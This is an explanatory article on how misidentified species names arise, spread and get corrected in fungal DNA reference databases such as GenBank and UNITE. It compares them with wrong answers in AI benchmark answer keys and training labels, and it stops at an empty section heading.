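# Misidentified entries in biological reference databases and mislabelled data in AI: how errors arise, spread and get corrected

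## What are reference databases and benchmark answer keys, and what counts as an error in them?

A reference database is a public collection of labelled entries that people compare new, unlabelled items against. One example is GenBank, the US public archive of DNA sequences, which the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs. It held more than six billion records in October 2026, according to NCBI's news site, NCBI Insights (2026). A record pairs a sequence with a label, such as the name of the species the DNA came from.

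In AI, developers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items labelled with answers. These answers make up the answer key, and developers treat them as correct when scoring. Models learn from collections of examples called training sets, many of which are also labelled.

All these collections contain some wrong labels. A biologist who gives a new fungus the name of its closest match in GenBank adopts the name an earlier depositor chose, and a developer who publishes a benchmark score similarly relies on the answers the benchmark's creators stored. Biologists have studied this problem in their databases for more than twenty years. How much of their experience applies to AI depends partly on how labels get into each kind of collection.

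### From a mushroom to a database record

Fungi are hard to identify by eye. *Unambiguous identification of fungi* (Lücking, Aime and colleagues, 2020) points out that most of the useful features are in the spore-producing parts, which have to be examined under a microscope, and that taxonomists know only about 140,000 of an estimated three million species. Mycologists therefore rely on DNA barcoding, which *Scaling up discovery of hidden diversity in fungi* (Yahr, Schoch and Dentinger, 2016) defines as the use of short, standard sequences to identify organisms.

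Suppose a collector in Vietnam cuts a *Trametes*, a tough, shelf-like mushroom, from a dead log, dries it and gives it to a museum with a note of the place and date. The dried mushroom is now a voucher, a preserved specimen or culture that lets others re-check the identity of a sequenced organism. When mycologists publish a new species name, they tie it to one specimen, called the type, which others consult in later disputes about what the name means. Sequences from types are the most reliable reference points in barcoding, but Yahr and colleagues could link only 23% of the named fungal species in the public archives to such a sequence.

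A laboratory then copies and reads the mushroom's internal transcribed spacer (ITS), a stretch of about 600 bases, or DNA letters, among the genes for the cell's protein-making machinery. The ITS is easy to work with because a fungus carries many copies of it, and it varies enough to tell many species apart. According to *Does One Size Fit All?*, Schoch and other mycologists proposed it as the standard barcode for fungi in 2012 after testing it on 185 species. They looked for a "barcode gap", meaning that sequences differ less within a species than between species. An earlier survey of 4,185 species had found that in at least three quarters of them the ITS varied by no more than 3%.

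The researcher then runs BLAST on the sequence. BLAST is the standard program for finding the most similar sequences in a database, and it returns a ranked list of records with their labels. A quick way to name the new sequence is to copy the label of the top record. Biologists call this annotation transfer; a plainer term is label copying.

Lücking and colleagues followed a real *Trametes* sequence from Vietnam through this step. The three best hits with a species name were all labelled "cf. *cubensis*" (the "cf." marks a tentative name), as were six of the top ten, so a hurried user might well have settled on *Trametes cubensis*. They then aligned many sequences at once, built an evolutionary tree from them and found that the fungus grouped with *Trametes menziesii*, a species first described from Indonesia. Some of the reference sequences involved had wrong names.

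Copying the top hit's name is safe only if the database covers enough species, its entries carry correct names, and everyone turns a degree of similarity into a name in the same way. Nilsson, Ryberg and colleagues (2006) set out these conditions in *Taxonomic Reliability of DNA Sequences in Public Sequence Databases* and judged that fungi met none of them satisfactorily. Coverage was still thin in 2020, when Lücking and colleagues counted sequences for some 45,000 named fungal species, about 30% of those known and 1–2% of those thought to exist. If nobody has sequenced the species being identified, the top hit may be a relative.

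The researcher now submits the sequence to GenBank. NCBI's submission form requires an organism name and, for a fungus, a strain name, a voucher or both. *How to publish a new fungal species, or name, version 3.0* also recommends filling in the collector, the date and the country. GenBank exchanges data every day with its European and Japanese counterparts, as NCBI's *GenBank Overview* explains. Together the three archives form the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which older papers call INSD. *The INSDC specifications* (Kodama, O'Cathail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the partners agreed on minimum standards that a record must meet before any of them will accept it. But under the INSDC's published policy (2002), the accuracy of a record, including the organism name, is the responsibility of the submitting author, "not of the database". The record then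 stays permanently accessible under its accession number, the code others use to cite it.

Within a few months the sequence should also turn up in UNITE, a curated database of fungal barcode sequences that now covers other organisms too. According to *The UNITE database for molecular identification and taxonomic communication of fungi* (Abarenkov, Nilsson and colleagues, 2023), the UNITE team imports ITS records from the INSDC every quarter and filters out those that are not ITS or that fuse the DNA of two organisms. Software groups the rest into species hypotheses, numbered clusters of similar sequences that researchers can cite even if the species has no name. Users can set the threshold for separating clusters between 0.5% and 3% difference. At 1%, two sequences that differ by more than that normally fall into separate clusters, but the team warns that adding a third sequence close to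 both can merge them.

By September 2026 UNITE held about 249,000 fungal clusters at that setting. UNITE's *Species Hypotheses statistics* imply that roughly 65% of these clusters contain no species name, 30% contain one, and between 4% and 5% contain two or more.

### From a question to a published score

Suppose a biology lecturer writes a question for an AI benchmark that asks which order (a rank above family) the false chanterelle (*Hygrophoropsis aurantiaca*) belongs to. The choices are (A) Cantharellales, (B) Boletales, (C) Agaricales and (D) Russulales. The correct answer is B. The true chanterelle belongs to Cantharellales, but the false chanterelle only resembles it.

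The lecturer types B into the answer key. A second expert may or may not check it. The benchmark's organisers publish the questions, often with the key, and a developer who wants to test a model runs it on all of them. A short program compares each answer with the key and computes:

score = (answers that match the key) ÷ (questions asked)

That fraction measures only how often the model's answers match the answer key. If the lecturer had typed A by mistake, a model that identified the fungus correctly would lose the point, and a model that confused the two chanterelles would gain it. The developer publishes the score, and customers and other researchers compare it with rival models' scores, usually without looking at individual questions.

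In training on labelled data, by contrast, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels, including the wrong ones, as closely as possible. A large language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large body of mostly unlabelled text or other data. It learns by predicting the next piece of text, so an error in the corpus is typically a false sentence rather than a false label. Developers may also ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a reward model on these preference labels to score other models' answers. Researchers call wrong labels in a dataset "label noise". It can be random, like a typing slip, or systematic, as when an annotator wrongly files every false chanterelle under Cantharellales.

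### Four kinds of fault

The word "error" covers several different things in these collections, and they call for different repairs.

A label is plainly wrong when the evidence contradicted it from the start. For example, if a *Trametes menziesii* were filed as *T. cubensis*, biologists would call the record a misidentified entry. An example from AI is the answer key that wrongly puts the false chanterelle in Cantharellales.

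An outdated label was correct, or at least standard, when it was written. For example, North American observers long recorded a fungus that causes black "tar spots" on maple leaves as *Rhytisma acerinum*. Mycologists later recognised a separate American species, *R. americanum*, so older records of that species now have the wrong name. A benchmark question that asks for the world's most populous country may still have "China" as its stored answer, although India overtook China in 2023 by United Nations estimates. In *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) distinguish archives such as GenBank, which keep data as understood when deposited, from "knowledgebases", which curators continually revise. They warn that less experienced users may mistake a historical label for a current one.

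Some outdated labels are easy to fix. *Taxonomy Identifiers (TaxId) for Biodiversity Genomics* gives the example of the peacock butterfly, which biologists have placed in four different genera since Linnaeus. NCBI's curators can change such a name once and keep the same identifier. If taxonomists split a species in two, though, someone has to work out which of the two each old record belongs to.

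It is not always clear whether a name is wrong or outdated. Evans and colleagues proposed moving the fungus that causes frosty pod rot, a serious disease of cacao, into the genus *Crinipellis* because its ITS sequence most closely matched that of the fungus then accepted as *Crinipellis perniciosa*. Lücking and colleagues summarise later analysis showing that *C. perniciosa* was not a true *Crinipellis* either.

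Other labels are true but too vague to use. Lücking and colleagues use chanterelles to distinguish accuracy from precision. Accuracy means telling a true chanterelle from a false one, and precision means telling which of several closely related true chanterelles it is. The label "uncultured fungus", which gave *The curse of the uncultured fungus* (Abarenkov, Kristiansson and colleagues, 2022) its title, may be accurate but has almost no precision. Vague entries can also obscure the right name. This happened in 20 cases when Nilsson and colleagues searched the archives with 240 well-identified fungi, even though the right name was near the top of the list. In AI, a photograph labelled "mushroom" is equally useless in a training set meant to teach a model which mushrooms are poisonous.

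Some items have no single right answer. The split gill mushroom, *Schizophyllum commune*, comprises geographically separate genetic lineages that taxonomists have not formally named. In the lichen *Thamnolia*, they have named groups below the species level to mark fine genetic differences. Whether a label should mark such a difference depends on convention and on what people need the name for. In other cases, taxonomists agree on the species but the ITS cannot separate them. Lücking and colleagues report this for between 6% and 17% of yeasts and filamentous fungi in recent barcode datasets. Another gene might settle those cases, but the ITS alone leaves more than one defensible name. Preference labels raise a similar difficulty in AI. Sensible people will disagree about whether a brief summary is better than a thorough one, yet a dataset with one vote per pair records only one of their opinions.

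### Why error rates depend on what people count

An audit checks labels against evidence other than the labels themselves. Suppose an auditor checks a benchmark of 1,000 questions and finds 30 wrong answers, 20 outdated ones, 10 too vague to score and 60 questions on which experts reasonably disagree. The auditor could honestly report an error rate of 3%, 5%, 6% or 12%, depending on which of these are counted as errors.

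The fungal figures have the same problem. Nilsson and colleagues examined 51,354 ITS sequences and counted separately the 27% that had no full species name. Among the sequences they could test, they estimated that 10% to 21% had compromised names, after allowing for synonyms (different names for the same species). If the tested sequences are typical of the other named ones, roughly 35% to 43% of all the records lack a usable, correct name, including those without a full species name.

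That estimate also depends on how the researchers looked for errors. They compared sequences with one another and treated nearly identical pairs with different species names as suspect, assuming that both sequences in a pair came from one species. If two distinct species have almost the same ITS sequence, the method flags correctly named records. It also misses a wrong name when the database has no nearly identical sequence under a different name. UNITE's clusters with two or more species names are similarly ambiguous because a cluster may contain a misidentified entry, an old synonym or two species whose ITS sequences are too similar to distinguish.

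### The comparison to test

In both fields, people treat stored labels as correct and build on them. Mycologists name new records by matching them to old ones, and AI developers rank models by an answer key or train them on labels they did not check. The similarity may be superficial, depending on who supplies the labels, what could prove them wrong and who is allowed to change them.

A name in GenBank comes from whoever submits the sequence. Submitters are often professional researchers, but they don't have to be. *Secondary data analysis* (2023) shows users how to link mushroom records on the nature-recording site iNaturalist to DNA sequences and submit them to GenBank. *DNA Barcoding for Identification of Consumer-Relevant Fungi Sold in New York* describes a young newcomer to genetics who set out to identify the species in two bags of dried mushrooms, using software that can export new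 barcodes directly to GenBank. Labels in AI datasets come from question writers, old exams, paid annotators and other AI models.

Researchers can in principle check a disputed fungal name against a voucher and a type specimen, but 82% of the records that Nilsson and colleagues examined did not explicitly refer to a voucher. A calculation or a document might settle a dispute over a benchmark answer, but for a preference label there may be only another person's opinion to check against.

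Submitters can correct the organism name or the voucher on their own GenBank records at any time by e-mailing a table to the archive, according to NCBI's *Updating Information on GenBank Records*. UNITE lets its users annotate records that other people submitted. A benchmark's publishers control its official version, but anyone who has the file can correct a private copy and report scores on that instead.

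## How many fungal DNA sequences carry the wrong name?

Biologists most often quote a figure of about 20%, which comes from studies from 2003 and 2006, when the archives were far smaller. Later checks of particular fungi have found error rates from 13% to 87%, while a large study of animal DNA put GenBank's error rate below 4%. The estimates differ in large part because the teams counted different things.

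### Where the 20% comes from

In *On the unreliability of published DNA sequences* (2003), Bridge, Roberts and colleagues checked three randomly chosen groups of fungi and concluded that up to 20% of the sequences might have the wrong name. Leray, Knowlton and colleagues report two of these counts in *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research* (2019). Twelve of 51 species in *Amanita*, the genus of the death cap, had the wrong genus name, as did 16 of 100 fungi in the order Helotiales. Most of these were mix-ups with distantly related fungi or with organisms that are not fungi.

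Nilsson and colleagues tried to estimate how many sequences were misnamed across fungi as a whole. They compared 51,354 ITS sequences with one another, but only 15,491 (30%) had a match close enough to test. Of these, 11% closely matched a different species in the same genus, and another 7% matched a species in a different genus. After the team allowed for synonyms, 3,231 records remained suspect.

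Their estimate ranges from 10% to 21% because a mismatch between two records does not show which one is wrong. For example, if two near-identical sequences are filed as the milk caps *Lactarius helvus* and *L. pallidus* but came from one species, at least one name is wrong, and both could be. If all 3,231 suspect records were wrong, the rate would be 3,231 ÷ 15,491, or 21%. If only one record in each pair were wrong, it would be about half that.

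The method catches only names that disagree, so if a laboratory gave the same wrong name to ten samples of one fungus, it would miss all ten errors. It could miss many errors this way, since 55% of all the sequences had their closest match in the same study.

The team's search with sequences from 240 well-identified fungi was closer to what an ordinary user would do. The sequences came from UNITE, then a small, closely vetted database of mycorrhizal fungi, which live in partnership with plant roots. For 49 species (20%), the top match had a different species name, although the archives held a record under the expected one.

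This time the researchers had an outside reference, provided that UNITE's names were right and that the ITS could tell the species apart. A mismatch still has more than one explanation. The top record may come from the same species as the UNITE sequence but have the wrong name. It may be a correctly named relative that came first only because the record filed under the expected name belongs to another fungus. Or both records may be misnamed.

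The 20% from this search is a share of species, whereas the 21% is an upper limit on a share of records. A single bad record can spoil the search for a species with twenty good ones if the bad one is the closest match. The two numbers therefore support each other less than their similarity suggests.

### Two months for twenty names

In *The unbearable lightness of sequenced-based identification*, Hofstetter, Buyck and colleagues (2019) checked far fewer names in much more depth. They gathered 294 collections of mushrooms and other large fungi from four plots in a Swiss beech forest and named them by running BLAST on their ITS sequences. The resulting list included 17 remarkable species. Some had never been recorded in Switzerland, others had been found there fewer than ten times, and several were of conservation concern.

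Taxonomists on the team then re-examined these names. They read the original publications, compared the mushrooms with published descriptions and, where necessary, built evolutionary trees. Four of the 17 turned out to be common species.

One of the four was the supposed *Lactarius helvus*, a vulnerable species in Switzerland that usually grows in bog moss near conifers. The sequence from the forest was identical to two GenBank records, one labelled *L. helvus* and the other *L. pallidus*, a common milk cap of beech woods. Other *L. helvus* records appeared more than 250 places lower in the results, so the team concluded that the top *L. helvus* record had the wrong name. The team couldn't resolve another case until they wrote to the researchers behind an earlier paper and compared the original data with GenBank. Names and sequences had become mismatched when the researchers deposited them.

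Some names were easy to confirm. For *Tricholomopsis flammula*, the 13 best matches all had the same name, and the nearest other species matched much less closely. Even so, checking about 20 identifications took nearly two months of full-time work.

Hofstetter and colleagues estimated that around 30% of ITS sequences were wrongly named and suggested that the share had grown since the earlier estimates. The evidence for both claims is weak. The team had selected the most surprising and problematic finds, and surprising identifications are more likely to be wrong than routine ones. Their method also differs too much from that of Nilsson and colleagues for the two percentages to show a trend.

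### Counts within single genera

Other mycologists have re-identified GenBank's sequences one genus at a time, usually by building a tree around type specimens or other trusted material. In *Addressing widespread misidentifications of traditional medicinal mushrooms in Sanghuangporus (Basidiomycota)*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a genus that people in China and neighbouring countries have used as medicine for 2,000 years. In *Taxonomic evaluation of Xylodon (Hymenochaetales, Basidiomycota) in Korea*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2021) checked nine species of crust-like, wood-rotting fungi.

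*Taxonomic evaluation of selected Ganoderma species and database sequence validation* (2017) and *A global meta-analysis of ITS rDNA sequences* (2020) cover *Ganoderma*, the genus that includes the medicinal mushroom lingzhi. *Validation of Fuscoporia (Hymenochaetales, Basidiomycota) ITS sequences and five new species* (2023) covers another group of wood-rotting fungi.

| Sequences checked | Study | Total | Counted as faulty | Faults included |
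|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sanghuangporus* | Shen and colleagues | 271 | 146 (54%) | Wrong, outdated and some genus-only names |
| Nine *Xylodon* species | Cho and colleagues | 553 | 404 (73%) | Wrong, outdated and vague names |
| *Fuscoporia* | *Validation of Fuscoporia* | 658 | 305 (46%) | Wrong and vague names, but not synonyms |
| Records named *Ganoderma lucidum* | *A global meta-analysis* | 482 | 375 (78%) | Records that belong to other species |
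| Records named *G. australe* | *A global meta-analysis* | 212 | 185 (87%) | Records that belong to other species |
| Records named *G. sichuanense* or a synonym | *Taxonomic evaluation of selected Ganoderma species* | 354 | 115 (32%) | Records that belong to other species |

Most of these percentages also count labels that aren't plainly wrong. In *Fuscoporia*, 196 of the 305 faulty labels were vague, such as "*Fuscoporia* sp." or "uncultured fungus". The other 109 were wrong names, which is 24% of the 462 sequences with a full species name and close to the upper estimate from 2006.

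The *Ganoderma* results depend on which names the researchers accepted. The 2017 study treated *G. lucidum* and *G. lingzhi* as alternative names for the Asian species *G. sichuanense*, so an Asian mushroom labelled *G. lucidum* counted as correct. The 2020 study accepted only records that belonged to *G. lucidum* itself. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 32% and 78%.

A single name accounts for almost half of the errors in *Xylodon*. GenBank listed 188 sequences of *X. flaviporus* as "*Hyphodontia tropica*", a name that was never validly published, and another 63 as *X. ovisporus*, a look-alike species. Only nine of the 260 *X. flaviporus* sequences had the right name, compared with 54 of the 58 *X. nespori* sequences.

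Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast between wild specimens and strains (living cultures). Names were faulty for 10 of 77 sequences from wild specimens (13%) and 134 of 192 from strains (70%). Most of the errors came from people who were not taxonomists, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the mushrooms' medicinal reputation attracts such depositors. One group sequenced the entire genome of a commercially grown strain of *S. vaninii* but labelled it *S. sanghuang*.

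Most of the ten faulty specimen records had a different kind of fault. Six had only the genus name in GenBank and belong to a species that Shen and colleagues merged with another in the same paper. A seventh belongs to a species they first described in that paper, so its depositor could not have given it the right name.

Averaging these studies would not give an error rate for all fungi, because mycologists tend to audit genera whose names are already confused. They are less likely to audit a genus with clear-cut species and few depositors.

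### Wrong records and missing records

Some sequences are misidentified because their species is missing from the reference database, rather than because an entry is mislabelled. Eldred and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Matching Using QIIME 2 and RDP Reveals Misidentified Sequences*, tried to separate these causes using 71 sequences from soil fungi. The sequences came from the gene for the large ribosomal subunit, which lies next to the ITS. The team ran them through two widely used programs, each of which matches sequences against its own reference collection. They also placed each sequence in an evolutionary tree by hand and treated that placement as correct.

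By this standard, the program QIIME 2 misidentified 21% of the sequences and the RDP Classifier misidentified 42%. More than half of these errors arose because the reference collections had too few sequences from the relevant group. Neither collection contained anything labelled *Xylodon*, for example, so QIIME 2 assigned a *Xylodon* sequence to its relative *Phellinus* with 95% confidence.

Mislabelled reference sequences caused some of the other errors. QIIME 2 named one sequence *Cunninghamella bertholletiae* with 93% confidence, but the tree placed it with *Rhizopus arrhizus*. The researchers then searched GenBank with the reference sequence that had led to this name and found that the reference probably came from a *Rhizopus* as well. Confusing the two genera can matter in medicine, because both include moulds that cause dangerous infections.

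These percentages are rough because they come from only 71 sequences, and they depend on the scoring. When the researchers gave partial credit for a correct genus or family, the RDP Classifier scored higher than QIIME 2. One of the references they counted as misidentified may just have an outdated name. They re-identified a record labelled *Lagarobasidium* as a *Xylodon*, but Cho and colleagues list *Lagarobasidium* as an older name for part of that genus.

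The Swiss survey shows how a species missing from the database can limit identification. In October 2017, BLAST could identify 22 of the forest's mushrooms only to the order Agaricales. A year later, after other researchers had deposited sequences of *Hydropus*, the same search led to a species name. In the meantime, a mycologist on the team had recognised the mushrooms from photographs.

### Why GenBank looks better for animals

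Leray and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion. They downloaded 4.7 million sequences of mitochondrial genes from more than 170,000 animal species and grouped those that were at least 97% alike. They treated any cluster containing more than one genus, family or higher group as a sign of a wrong label. In the largest clusters, and in all those that mixed orders or higher groups, they used evolutionary trees to look for the mislabelled sequences. For the rest, they calculated a minimum and a maximum number of errors.

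They found that about 0.01% of the sequences had the wrong class and at most 0.05% the wrong order. Between 0.17% and 0.95% were wrong at the level of family or above, and between 0.73% and 3.47% at the level of genus or above. In the large clusters, 55% of the sequences with a wrong family or genus had the correct name when their authors deposited them, but taxonomists later revised the classification.

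The maximum figures are worst-case estimates, because they assume that the rarest label in a cluster is the right one. In the clusters the team examined, the most common label was right 95% of the time. In fungi, however, the most common label can be wrong, as the 251 misnamed sequences of *X. flaviporus* show.

Leray and colleagues did not test species names. They reasoned that a cluster might contain several species because the gene varies too little between them or because taxonomists disagree, and that finding the cause would require experts on each group. The fungal estimate of 10% to 21%, by contrast, is mainly about species names.

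It is fairer to compare fungi and animals at the same rank, genus. Before allowing for synonyms, Nilsson and colleagues found that 7% of their testable fungal sequences closely matched a species in another genus. That figure can include both records in a pair, so it is closer to a maximum than to a best estimate. It is about twice the animal maximum of 3.47%, whereas the headline fungal figure of 21% is about six times that maximum. The genes and similarity thresholds differ, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that taxonomic rank explains a large part of the sixfold gap.

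Animal records can also be unreliable at species level. *A review of the earthworm Amynthas masatakae (Beddard, 1892)* (2024) found that 36 of 53 GenBank sequences of that species had the wrong name. It also found problems with 10 of the 28 names in the most-cited paper on earthworm barcoding. Earthworms are hard to identify, so these results are not typical of animals, just as those for *Ganoderma* are not typical of fungi.

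The kind of organism accounts for some of the remaining difference. Leray and colleagues note that fungi, parasites and very small animals are harder to identify and harder to sample without contamination. *Parasites of parasites* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports that 88 of the 671 GenBank sequences named as *Ampelomyces*, a genus of fungi that live on powdery mildews, fell outside the main branch of the genus and were probably mislabelled. That is 13%, compared with at most 3.47% at genus level in the animal study.

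A low average error rate can also hide errors that matter greatly to some users. *Semi-automated sequence curation for reliable reference datasets* (2024) found 127 fungal sequences filed as plants in GenBank. One of them came from the mould *Alternaria* but was the only sequence of its barcode region available for *Rumex stenophyllus*, a species of dock. Anyone who sequenced that region from the real plant would have found no correct record to match.

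### The rate today

No later study appears to have repeated the 2006 comparison across all fungi, and researchers still use its figure. *Investigating fungal diversity through metabarcoding for environmental samples* (2025) cites Nilsson and colleagues for the claim that up to 20% of sequences in public repositories can be wrongly labelled. *Correction of GenBank's taxonomic entry error raises a new issue* (2025), a paper about fish, gives up to 20% "or even 30%" for fungi and cites Hofstetter and colleagues for the higher figure. It applies both figures to fungal DNA records in general, although both teams looked only at the ITS. Shen and colleagues describe the difference between the two figures as an increase over time, which the two studies can't establish.

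Checks published since 2024 are all narrow. *Phylogenomics reveals extensive misidentification of fungal strains from the genus Aspergillus* (2024) compared whole genomes and found seven in NCBI's collection mislabelled as type strains. Such mistakes are especially troublesome because auditors judge other records against type strains.

In a survey of Australian club and coral fungi, *Diverse, Cryptic, and Undescribed* (2025) reports that 20% of the reference sequences for particular species fell into more than one cluster. Wrong names could explain this, but so could species that nobody has yet told apart. Another possible explanation, from *Figures of merit and statistics for detecting faulty species identification* (2020), is that a single fungus may carry several different copies of the ITS.

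UNITE's statistics for September 2026 give a rough indication of the current error rate for fungi as a whole. At the 1% setting, about one in eight of the clusters that contain a species name have two or more different names. Some of these clusters contain no wrong name, and a cluster whose only name is wrong isn't counted among them. The figure is a share of clusters, so it can't be compared with the 2006 figure of 10% to 21% of records. Whether the overall rate has risen or fallen since 2006 is unknown.

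A better estimate would require an expert to check a random sample of records against their specimens. At the Swiss team's pace of about ten names a month, checking 1,000 records would take more than eight years. Routine names would take less time than the difficult ones the team chose, but many records have no preserved specimen to check.

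## How do wrong names enter GenBank and UNITE, and why do they stay?

A sequence can get a wrong name at any point from collecting the specimen to submitting the record to GenBank, and a correct name can become wrong later when taxonomists revise a species. Once the record is public, GenBank's staff will normally change the name only if the submitter asks. UNITE lets other people correct its own copy, but new records arrive faster than its users can check them.

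### Where the errors come from

Some errors begin with the specimen, as when a collector mistakes a mushroom for a similar species. Many samples have far fewer visible features to identify them by than a mushroom does. *Improving ITS sequence data for identification of plant pathogenic fungi* (Nilsson, Hyde and colleagues, 2014) traces many misidentified sequences to researchers, often not taxonomists, who gave species names to unknown strains, environmental samples or sterile mycelium (fungal threads without spores).

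In other cases the specimen has the right name but the laboratory sequences another organism's DNA. Moulds grow inside some boletes, so a sample cut from a correctly identified bolete may yield the mould's ITS, which the depositor then files under the bolete's name. Fungi that live inside lichens can cause the same error, as can a stray spore in the laboratory.

Laboratory work can also create a sequence that no organism has. To get enough DNA to read, technicians copy the ITS many times with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). The copying may stop partway along the ITS. If the sample contains two fungi, the unfinished copy from one can attach to the other's DNA in the next round and continue from there. The result is a chimera, a sequence that begins with one organism's DNA and ends with another's, so no species name is right for it. The ITS is prone to this because a short gene in the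 middle of it barely differs between fungi, which lets an unfinished copy from one fungus fit the DNA of another.

A submitter with no firm identification may copy the name of the top BLAST match. Nilsson, Hyde and colleagues point out that many of the top matches often have similar scores, and that searching with part of the ITS can give different results from searching with all of it.

Other submitters hardly try to name their sequences. Abarenkov and colleagues examined 767,918 full-length ITS sequences that were public in November 2020 and found that 95,055 had labels no more specific than "uncultured fungus" or "fungal sp." For 73% of these, a close match with a more informative name had been public for at least a week before the sequence was released. Judging by the journals in which the sequences appeared, mycologists deposited more than a fifth of the vague records. The share of needlessly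 vague labels did not fall between 2001 and 2020. The team suspects this is mainly because submitters feel they lack time and are little aware of the consequences.

Some errors are clerical and happen during submission. The Swiss forest survey traced one wrong name to a mix-up of names and sequences during deposit. Nilsson, Hyde and colleagues found 38 sequences that submitters had labelled as ITS but that came from other stretches of DNA.

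A name can also become wrong after deposit. In 2009 mycologists identified the fungus that was killing Europe's ash trees as *Hymenoscyphus albidus*, a harmless species known for more than a century. Two years later, genetic work showed that the fungus was a separate species that looked almost the same. It was first named *H. pseudoalbidus* and is now called *H. fraxineus*. Anyone who deposited its DNA as *H. albidus* in the meantime was following the best taxonomy available. Some of the records named *H. albidus* really are that species, so NCBI's curators can't correct the others by renaming every *H. albidus* record.

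### Who can change a GenBank record

NCBI says new submissions go through automated and manual checks, but the staff never see the mushroom a sequence came from. Under the rules in NCBI's *Submit to GenBank*, as revised in May 2008, staff forward later reports of wrong names to the submitters and change a record only if the submitters ask them to.

The policy's one exception is that staff may edit a record to agree with the publication it cites if they can no longer contact the submitters. This would let them fix a clerical slip, such as two swapped names, but not a misidentified fungus if the publication has the same wrong name.

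The rule seems to have changed little. In 2021, Eldred and colleagues still wrote in *Simple Matching Using QIIME 2 and RDP Reveals Misidentified Sequences* that only the original authors could rename or delete a GenBank sequence. NCBI's update instructions from April 2026 are for people who want to change their own records and give no procedure for anyone else.

NCBI has been more willing to step in for whole genomes. Grens reported in *Mislabeled Genomes to be Fixed* on a plan to correct misnamed genomes in GenBank. One scientist welcomed the plan because public health laboratories routinely use those genomes for surveillance.

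Submitters had rarely used their right to make changes when Nilsson and colleagues examined the fungal records in 2006. They had updated the DNA data in fewer than 1% of the ITS records. That figure doesn't include name changes, so it doesn't show how many names submitters had corrected.

The same study shows how little information outsiders had for checking a name. Besides the 82% of records without an explicit voucher reference, 63% did not give the country of origin, and fewer than 1% named the person who had collected or identified the fungus. Among records from the previous 16 months, the share without a voucher reference was also 82%. Submitters had marked 42% of all records as unpublished, but about 40% of these had appeared in a publication. Staff who could not reach the submitter of such a record would have had no cited paper to check.

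These figures are twenty years old, and newer counts of vouchers and updates across all fungi are lacking. The share of records without a full species name has been counted more recently. It was 27% in 2006 and 42% in the 2020 collection that Abarenkov and colleagues studied. The second count included only full-length sequences, which may explain part of the rise.

### The 2008 dispute

In March 2008, a group of 256 researchers asked GenBank to let outsiders correct its records. They argued in a letter to *Science*, *Preserving Accuracy in GenBank* (Bidartondo et al.), that the existing system could not last because authors eventually leave the field. After that, nobody corrects their records, but other researchers keep using the names to identify new sequences.

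The letter proposed handling disputed names on DNA records the way museums handle them on preserved plants and animals. When a botanist disagrees with the name on a dried plant, the museum keeps the original label, attaches the new opinion to the specimen, and files the plant under the revised name. Under the proposal, each change to a DNA record would also need support from published, peer-reviewed work.

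GenBank already had a section for third-party annotation, but NCBI had designed it for researchers who wanted to mark genes on someone else's sequence or join several sequences into a longer one. Bidartondo and colleagues complained that using it to correct a name created a second record of the same sequence under the new name and left the old record in place, with no warning or link. They also considered outside databases a poor substitute, because nobody could guarantee that those databases would last.

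David Lipman, then NCBI's director, rejected the proposal. He told *Science* that changing other people's records wholesale "goes against our idea of an archive" and added, "It would be chaos." *Proposal to 'Wikify' GenBank Meets Stiff Resistance* (Cowell, 2008), a mailing-list discussion, includes these remarks and several biologists' irritated replies.

An archive has good reason to keep records as they were submitted, because readers who look up a GenBank record cited in a paper need to find the same information the paper used. But the mycologists had not asked GenBank to overwrite anything. Their proposal would have kept the original name visible, so Lipman's objection applies more to unrestricted editing than to the scheme in the letter.

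James Hu and other scientists building wikis for biological data replied that their problem so far was "not chaos, but lack of participation", according to the text reproduced in EcoliWiki's *Letter to Science about wikifying genome information* (2008). They had begun to train supervised undergraduates as curators, partly to give established scientists a reason to join in. They also suggested that GenBank leave its records unchanged and link to corrections held elsewhere.

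Experience with fungi supports Hu's group. Six years later, Nilsson, Hyde and colleagues noted that users could propose changes to the public archives, but that few did so when they found a bad sequence. Opening GenBank to outside correction would therefore have removed one barrier without supplying people to make the corrections.

### How UNITE treats the same records

The UNITE team launched its database in 2003 for the mycorrhizal fungi of northern Europe and later extended it to all public fungal ITS sequences. The team chose to correct a copy of these sequences. *Towards a unified paradigm for sequence-based identification of Fungi* (Kõljalg, Nilsson and colleagues, 2013) describes most of the procedure, which the team has since refined.

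After each import and quality check, software groups sequences that are at least 80% alike into broad clusters, roughly the size of a genus or family, then divides each cluster into species hypotheses. No single threshold suits all fungi. Experts at a 2013 workshop used a 1% difference to separate many species of *Cortinarius*, a large genus of mushrooms, but 3% for many lichen fungi.

Each species hypothesis has a code, such as SH133781.05FU for the ash-killing fungus. The first six digits identify the cluster, "05" is the database version and "FU" stands for fungi.

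The software then chooses one sequence to represent the cluster. The 2013 version calculated a consensus from the most common base at each position and picked the real sequence closest to it. The choice can be poor if one laboratory sequenced the same specimen many times, since those copies dominate the consensus. An expert can replace it with a "reference sequence", preferably from a type specimen. If no good type sequence exists, the experts look for one from the same region as the type. They prefer DNA from a preserved mushroom or living culture to DNA from roots or soil.

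To name the cluster, the software compares its members' labels. Abarenkov and colleagues give the example of five sequences labelled *Amanita muscaria*, the fly agaric, and one labelled only "Basidiomycota sp.", after the large division of fungi to which it belongs. The vague label doesn't contradict the others, so the cluster is named *A. muscaria*. If a cluster contains one sequence labelled *A. muscaria* and one labelled *Cantharellus cibarius*, a chanterelle, the software names it after the lowest group that contains both species, the class Agaricomycetes, which includes most mushrooms.

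This rule keeps the software from choosing a wrong species name when the labels disagree, but it can also discard a correct one. If the software applies the rule as strictly to large clusters as it does in this two-sequence example, one misidentified entry could leave an otherwise well-named cluster without a species name until somebody intervenes.

Any registered UNITE user can change a name in a few clicks, without the submitter's permission. UNITE displays the revised name beside the original one from the public archives, much as Bidartondo and colleagues had wanted GenBank to do. GenBank's BLAST results still show the submitter's name, but they link to UNITE's species hypotheses, so a user can reach the revised name with one click.

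### What the correction campaigns achieved

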